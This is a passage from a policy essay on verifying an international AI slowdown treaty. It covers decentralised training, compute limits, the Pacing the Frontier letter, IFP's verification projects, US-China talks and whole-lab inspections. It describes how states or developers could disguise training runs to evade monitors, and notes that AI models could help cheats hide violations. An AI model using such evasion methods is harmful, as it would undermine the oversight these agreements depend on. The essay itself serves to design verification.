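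Finding out late would still have some value. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that releasing a model's weights does not let everyone run it on a large scale, because that takes expensive chips, usually in large clusters. Governments could still deny those chips to whoever held a copy. But Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, and a copy could also be used to train smaller models. Containing a stolen model would therefore require much closer control of small clusters than preventing its training would have.

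### Training spread over many sites

A developer can divide a training run among several sites, whereas a state cannot test a 150-kiloton bomb by setting off ten 15-kiloton bombs in different places. The usual method is to put a copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different data, and regularly combine the changes. Traditionally, the sites had to combine them after every training step. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 that way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

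Newer methods let each site work alone for longer. With DiLoCo, the best-known method, sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which reduces traffic by up to 500-fold. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights across several continents, with sites exchanging results only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent traffic is hard for monitors to recognise, and Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could deliberately make it more irregular.

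Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training because the two require different responses. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own data centres. Google and OpenAI have already done this, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a newer Google method that links distant sites and copes better with hardware failures. Monitors who watched all the large sites could follow such a run. In decentralised training, volunteers pool their chips over the internet without a central coordinator. No project has fully achieved this, but if one did, inspectors would have no operator to question and no single site to shut down.

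Opinions differ about how serious a threat decentralised training poses. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. Their computation was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that their organisers could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Decentralised training is also less efficient. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and a simple extrapolation suggests that a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much as a run at one site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic and warns that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

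The comparison with the frontier is the wrong one for a treaty as strict as MIRI's. In late 2025 the largest active network that Epoch AI found was performing about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. It could have reached the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{9 \times 10^{17}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds, or 13 days}$$

That network was public, and a government could have ordered its members to stop. A state that wanted to cheat could secretly use the same methods across its own small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even modest advances would force inspectors to monitor small sites as well as large ones. Scher therefore suggests that a treaty might also ban research on decentralised training.

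### Can a treaty keep up?

The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to keep lowering the limits, which the draft agreement allows. The progress is well documented, but nobody knows how fast the limits would have to fall. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the largest unregistered cluster allowed would have to shrink from 16 H100s to five after one year, and to less than one chip after three. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that controlling AI by limiting computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try. Lowering the limits can therefore work for a few years, but a long halt also requires slowing algorithmic research.

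Limits on publication might slow algorithmic progress. The United States has classified nuclear weapon designs by default since the 1950s and can prohibit the publication of sensitive patent applications. Barnett and colleagues rate restrictions on releasing models as ready to use, but think that protecting algorithmic secrets would take significant work. An algorithm may be a single idea that an employee can remember, and what is already public may be only several months behind the frontier. No study has measured how much secrecy would slow AI research. The case for checking methods during training is also untested, though its reasoning about small secret projects is sound.

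Researchers have done more work on the claim that scarce computation would itself slow the search for algorithms. If so, controls on chips would partly substitute for controls on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the claim with experiments comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of different sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of discoveries may have been the growing benefit of one or two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the measured gains would have been much smaller if computation had not grown.

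A treaty that stopped runs from growing would end that part of the progress. For runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the study suggests a gain of perhaps 20-fold over ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year. But its experiments went only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the draft's limit, and did not test better data or later stages of training. Epoch AI notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

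Economists have approached the same question with models of research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where E is the computation spent on experiments, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. If E stops growing, progress continues but slows down. With β set to 1 as an illustration, a field that had been improving threefold a year would improve only 4.3-fold over the next three years, instead of 27-fold.

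However, because the equation leaves out researchers' labour, it assumes that experiments limit the discovery of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this is contestable. They tested their model on two families of AI models and found roughly the predicted relation between training computation and the length of tasks the models could complete. That result supports a different part of the theory, not this assumption.

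Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested that claim more directly. They used data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can replace computation. A value above 1 means extra labour can largely make up for missing chips, while a value near 0 means it cannot. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research computation alike, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier scale. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company always spent a third as much computation on research as on training.

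If the lower of the two results is right, restricting chips would slow even a very large number of automated researchers, but if the higher one is right, they could make up for much of the missing hardware by designing better experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long AI agreements can last, takes a middle position and assumes that quadrupling research computation doubles the pace of progress. By the same rule, a treaty that left researchers with 1% of their computation would slow progress tenfold. Progress of threefold a year would fall to about 1.12-fold, and after three years the 10²⁴ limit would allow only what now takes 1.4 × 10²⁴. The limit would then be nearly as stable as one measured in kilotons, but this depends on the assumed relationship between computation and progress. Epoch AI has suggested studying what happens to progress when researchers run short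 of computation.

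## What a research programme for an AI halt would do

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

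The letter does not call for an immediate slowdown. It sets no threshold for when one should begin, proposes no budget and does not mention verification, although rivals would find it hard to keep to a slowdown without verification.

### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, almost a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier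 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore good evidence that managers also see competition as an obstacle to slowing down, and poor evidence of a revolt by employees. The companies gave up little by endorsing it, since it commits them to nothing.

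The signatories disagree about what they want the tools for. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks governments may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they do not want a pause. A request for research could attract all of these people because it leaves the decision on whether to slow or halt development for later.

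### The Institute for Progress's list of projects

In August, IFP turned the request into a list of projects. The main one is an AI Verification Consortium, which industry would lead jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models. IFP says that no organisation is responsible for having verification technology ready if governments need it soon.

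| Proposal | Purpose | Cost or scale that IFP mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Set goals and deadlines, make grants and coordinate the other projects | None |
| Hardware testbeds | Let engineers build, tamper with and break verification equipment on real AI servers | More than $3 million for one large system, perhaps tens of millions for a cluster |
| Small prizes | Pay anyone who solves a well-defined problem | More than $4 million in an earlier cryptography competition |
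| Adversarial contest | Have teams make mock agreements and try to break them | A cluster of under 1 megawatt for each team |
| Verifiable data centre | Find out whether the components work together at an acceptable cost | None |
| DARPA programme | Build complete prototypes, following Project Vela | None |
| National Science Foundation programme | Pay for the underlying science | Could use part of $1.5 billion already allocated to a broader ten-year initiative |

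Prizes suit problems where anyone can tell whether a solution works. One such problem is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact about a computation without revealing anything else about it. In principle, a company could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret. These proofs currently take far too much computation for frontier models. The earlier competition that IFP cites sped up several kinds of proof by average factors of 2.3 to 11.3, and one entry was 150 times faster.

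In the adversarial contest, each team would control a small cluster and run real AI jobs on it. The teams would agree on rules, such as running existing models but training no new ones. A team could win a prize by breaking a rule without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The company Lucid Computing is developing the idea with others. IFP concedes that no contest could match what a leading intelligence service would do. For example, contestants cannot blackmail one another's employees, so the judges would have to consider such attacks on paper.

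IFP wants the US government involved partly because rival companies may not cooperate closely without it, and partly because officials know what negotiators would need to verify. It admits that American involvement might make other governments trust the technology less. Ideally those governments would take part in the work or at least observe it, but IFP thinks a quick start matters more. Project Vela also began as an American effort, and other countries shared in the design only later, through the Group of Scientific Experts.

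### Fifty people

IFP estimates that "barely 50 people" in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. It gives no figure for the field's funding, but if each person costs $300,000 a year to employ and equip, the total is about $15 million a year. American seismology had similarly little funding before Project Vela, at $0.7 million a year, or roughly $8 million in today's money.

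The $18 million a year that the Berkner Panel recommended in 1959 would be about $200 million today. That would pay for more than 600 people at $300,000 each, though much of the money would go on hardware. IFP quotes a RAND estimate that a small data centre designed to protect AI models from theft would cost $37 to 50 million. A verifiable data centre is a different project, but if it cost about the same, a programme on the Berkner Panel's scale could afford one and several testbeds.

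Recruiting hundreds of specialists would probably take longer than finding the money. Some could come from among the letter's signatories. If one in 20 of them moved to verification research, the field would more than double in size.

DARPA and the National Science Foundation, with help from CAISI, developed AI Forge, a programme to fund university research on making AI systems easier to understand, easier to control and harder to trick. Their request for ideas drew nearly 130 responses. Some of the results could help treaty monitors, who would need AI inspectors that a cheat could not easily mislead. But the programme's stated aim is to make AI reliable enough for national security work, and none of its three research areas covers checking on a rival's data centres.

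A treaty may require governments to agree on what a model could do as well as on what its developer's chips have computed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Research on the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. For now, limits on computation are therefore easier to verify than limits on dangerous capabilities.

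### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to verify anything. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would begin a dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). At a summit in Washington in September, they also agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

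ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that describe their dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next session due in November. The two sides use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "AI".

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on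 safety. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be extremely hard to check from outside, since it concerns how officers use software inside secret military systems.

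An incident channel could still be useful preparation, because officials who have used one to explain an accident will know whom to call about a suspicious data centre. IFP wants the American side to use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each country might accept, and whether the two governments or a third party should do the checking.

IFP's other advice could make that conversation harder. In the same report, it urges Washington to tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment and to extend the American lead over China, which it estimates at about eight months. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that verification was meant to preserve that lead, much as Soviet negotiators distrusted the nuclear explosions planned for Vela's seismic research.

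### Baker's case for starting with an incomplete system

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) made an early and detailed case for this kind of preparation. The paper covers test bans, limits on American and Soviet weapons, and the treaties under which most countries promise never to build nuclear weapons. For each difficulty that AI monitors would face, Baker asked whether some nuclear verification system had overcome one at least as great.

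The answer was usually yes, provided that governments prepared. For example, a government might not want to reveal where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker also roughly estimated that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as governments already accept for inspections of nuclear material, or less.

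Baker recommended that engineers develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, assuming that inspectors can enter the building. He also recommended that governments set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers to extend it quickly later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers tried inspections on medium-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones.

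The historical record is encouraging, but it cannot include violations that nobody discovered. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems. Weaker systems did fail, as when Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments strengthened the inspections afterwards.

Iraq had not yet built a bomb when its programme was discovered, so governments had time to correct the mistake. AI monitors might not have that time, because a developer can copy a model as soon as its training ends. This is a reason to use early, incomplete verification systems for modest agreements, where a missed violation would do little harm. As an early application, IFP suggests that companies could use them to prove to one another that they had left dangerous research on viruses out of their training data. Such uses might also attract funding from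 companies that do not expect a treaty.

### Why not send inspectors now?

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argue that governments do not need to wait for new technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. Inspectors could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of every job on the company's chips, but could not change anything.

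AI companies already collect most of these records for their own use. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computation and ask what each was for. They could use AI agents to search the rest for signs of forbidden work. Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough to enforce quite detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision.

One objection to inspections is that they would expose the companies' most valuable secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal those secrets. Staff move between companies and share discoveries on internal message boards, and a foreign intelligence service can bribe employees or break into computers. If they are right, inspections would reveal little that a determined rival could not get anyway.

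That point is fair for training methods, but less convincing for everything else on the companies' computers. Their customers may include armed forces and intelligence agencies, whose work would be in the same records. A government may also tolerate a secret leaking slowly but refuse to hand it over. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspections mostly involved simple measurement, as Baker notes, and inspectors learn much less from counting warheads than from reading a company's messages.

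Inspectors inside known laboratories also cannot see hidden ones. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden laboratories using chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, but these methods could still miss tens of thousands of chips. More research on finding old chips would help, no matter how open the known laboratories were.

IFP largely accepts that inspection could work. It says that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether governments would accept that burden. Choussat and Khoja expect that both would after a severe enough shock. Verification research could make a less intrusive agreement possible, which governments might accept after a smaller shock.

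Political will and technology can thus partly substitute for each other. In early 1963 both superpowers wanted a comprehensive test ban enough to offer some inspections, but they could not agree on how many. Instruments that left fewer seismic events unexplained might have brought their numbers closer. In 1985, when the Reagan administration did not want a ban, better instruments would have made no difference. Trump's rejection of global AI rules suggests that the situation in late 2026 is closer to that of 1985, at least on the American side. Choussat and Khoja are right that research cannot create the missing political will.

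The value of research also depends on which agreement governments want. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could in practice mean pausing it. If governments wanted to switch off every large cluster, inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips in those clusters were idle, which needs little new technology. Inspectors would need much more new technology if companies kept serving customers and doing approved research on the same chips. New ways to classify workloads would therefore matter less for a complete shutdown, but inspectors would still need to find hidden chips.

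The two approaches can also support each other. Choussat and Khoja expect that inspections could sustain a slowdown for years while engineers develop better methods. Inspectors inside a working laboratory could record honest training runs, which outside researchers now have to imitate on a few chips.

### Can research become a reason to wait?

Politicians can ask for more research to avoid making a decision. Choussat and Khoja complain that sceptics already treat a slowdown as something that must wait for years of engineering. An AI company could likewise agree to develop verification tools while training larger models as fast as before. With nuclear test bans, some American officials reportedly liked CORRTEX, a method of measuring explosions with a cable, because working on it would postpone a ban.

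Research can also produce discouraging results. Project Vela's early work showed that first motions were a poor test for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, and that depth estimates could be wrong by more than 100 km. An AI programme would probably discover new ways to disguise training before it found ways to detect them. Opponents of an agreement would quote those results, even if later work solved the problem.

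In a related criticism that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nate Soares of MIRI says the language of the Pacing the Frontier letter is far too mild for the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. On this view, asking for the option to slow down later understates what should happen now. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is milder than the facts justify, but thinks a stronger one would have attracted fewer signatures. He also thinks governments could not slow AI development well without doing the preparatory work first.

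The risk of delay is serious only if governments would otherwise act. The US government showed little sign of being about to agree to a halt when the letter appeared, so a research programme would not have postponed much. A major accident could change this quickly. Governments might then use a half-finished programme as a reason to wait for its results, even though whole-lab inspection or a temporary shutdown was already available.

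To guard against this, a programme's organisers could start by publishing a list of agreements that governments can already check, and say how intrusive the checks would be for each. They could also fix the standard that a new method must meet, so that nobody could raise it whenever the method improved, as American officials did with seismology. And they could leave governments to decide whether a halt is desirable, as the Group of Scientific Experts did with the test ban.

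### Known cases, cheats and joint trials

A programme first needs a large collection of recordings from known computing jobs. It should cover training, ordinary use and other heavy computing, on many kinds of chip and at different scales. Researchers should keep some recordings secret until they test a method, so that its designers cannot adjust the method to fit those recordings. AI monitors would use the collection to calibrate their methods, as seismologists did with explosions of known yield.

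The collection has to be large because a short run of successes proves little. Suppose a method has a true error rate of q and makes no errors in n independent trials. The chance of this happening is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, researchers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a method catches all 30 disguised training runs in a test, researchers can conclude only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one honest job in 1,000, they need to test it on about 3,000 honest jobs without a false alarm. If each job takes a day, 100 machines could run them all in a month.

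A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 may not be good enough, since monthly checks on 5,000 clusters would produce 60 false alarms a year. Reducing this to one a year would require a rate of one in 60,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 180,000 trials without a false alarm. Combining two independent kinds of check would require fewer trials.

The formula assumes that future cases resemble the trials. An honest operator's jobs may, but a cheat will look for a disguise that the trials left out. The programme therefore needs teams that try to defeat the methods and gain nothing if the methods succeed. IFP's contest would provide some of these teams, and IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to attack the verifiable data centre.

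An intelligence agency that tests a verification method may prefer to keep any weakness it finds secret, either to exploit it or to catch a rival doing so. Researchers could then spend years improving a method that the agency knows is useless. The organisers should at least require agencies to report whether an attack worked, even if the details stay classified.

Teams should also find out which promises nobody can verify, so that negotiators know before they write them into a treaty. IFP lists mock agreements of increasing difficulty for its contest. One of the simpler ones bans training new models. One of the hardest lets companies train models by trial and error only if the purpose is to make them safer. Checking this would mean establishing the purpose of the training, which IFP says may be impossible in principle.

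Finally, rivals have to try the methods together. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a method that American engineers alone had designed, tested and approved, and vice versa. IFP suggests cooperation among national AI institutes, but their existing ten-member network does not include China, so joint trials with China would need a separate arrangement.

In a first trial, engineers from both countries could run publicly available models on a small cluster, take turns breaking a simple rule, and compare their instrument readings. The trial would not need either country's best models or most sensitive sites. Seismologists practised in much the same way on natural earthquakes. The engineers could also use the trial to agree on how to handle alarms and accidental faults, as Cankaya recommends.

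### Three years or thirty

A research programme may not have much time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If these dates are right, a programme that started in 2027 would have between one and five years. Seismologists took about a decade to reach the standard that Washington had wanted in 1963, and designing the treaty's monitoring network took two more decades.

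AI researchers can run experiments much faster than seismologists could. Seismologists had to wait for earthquakes or persuade a government to set off an explosion, but an engineer can start a training run at any time and repeat it the same day with a new disguise. However, AI researchers lack examples of how a government would really cheat.

AI could also do some of the work. IFP reports an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in about a week, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. If AI is as well suited to verification research, a field of 50 people might accomplish much more with it than without it. But the same models would help cheats find ways to hide violations, so faster research does not guarantee that violations will become easier to detect.

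Other parts of the work will not go much faster. Chip makers need years to design and produce a new generation of chips, and older chips remain in use. Engineers would have to install equipment in thousands of data centres and replace it as the hardware changed. Two governments that distrust each other may take months to agree on who can enter a building.

Within three years, well before it finished, Project Vela had greatly reduced the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes that seismologists could not explain. A comparable early goal for AI would be to find out whether metering power and rerunning jobs can reliably expose forbidden training at a declared data centre while independent teams try to defeat these checks. Engineers could do much of this with existing chips, so two or three years is plausible if funding and staff arrive soon. Developing chips that both Washington and Beijing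 trust would probably take much longer.

Joint trials may take the longest to arrange, because neither more money nor better AI can make China or the United States take part. Organisers should therefore propose them at the start, with simple instruments, instead of waiting until one side has a finished system to offer.
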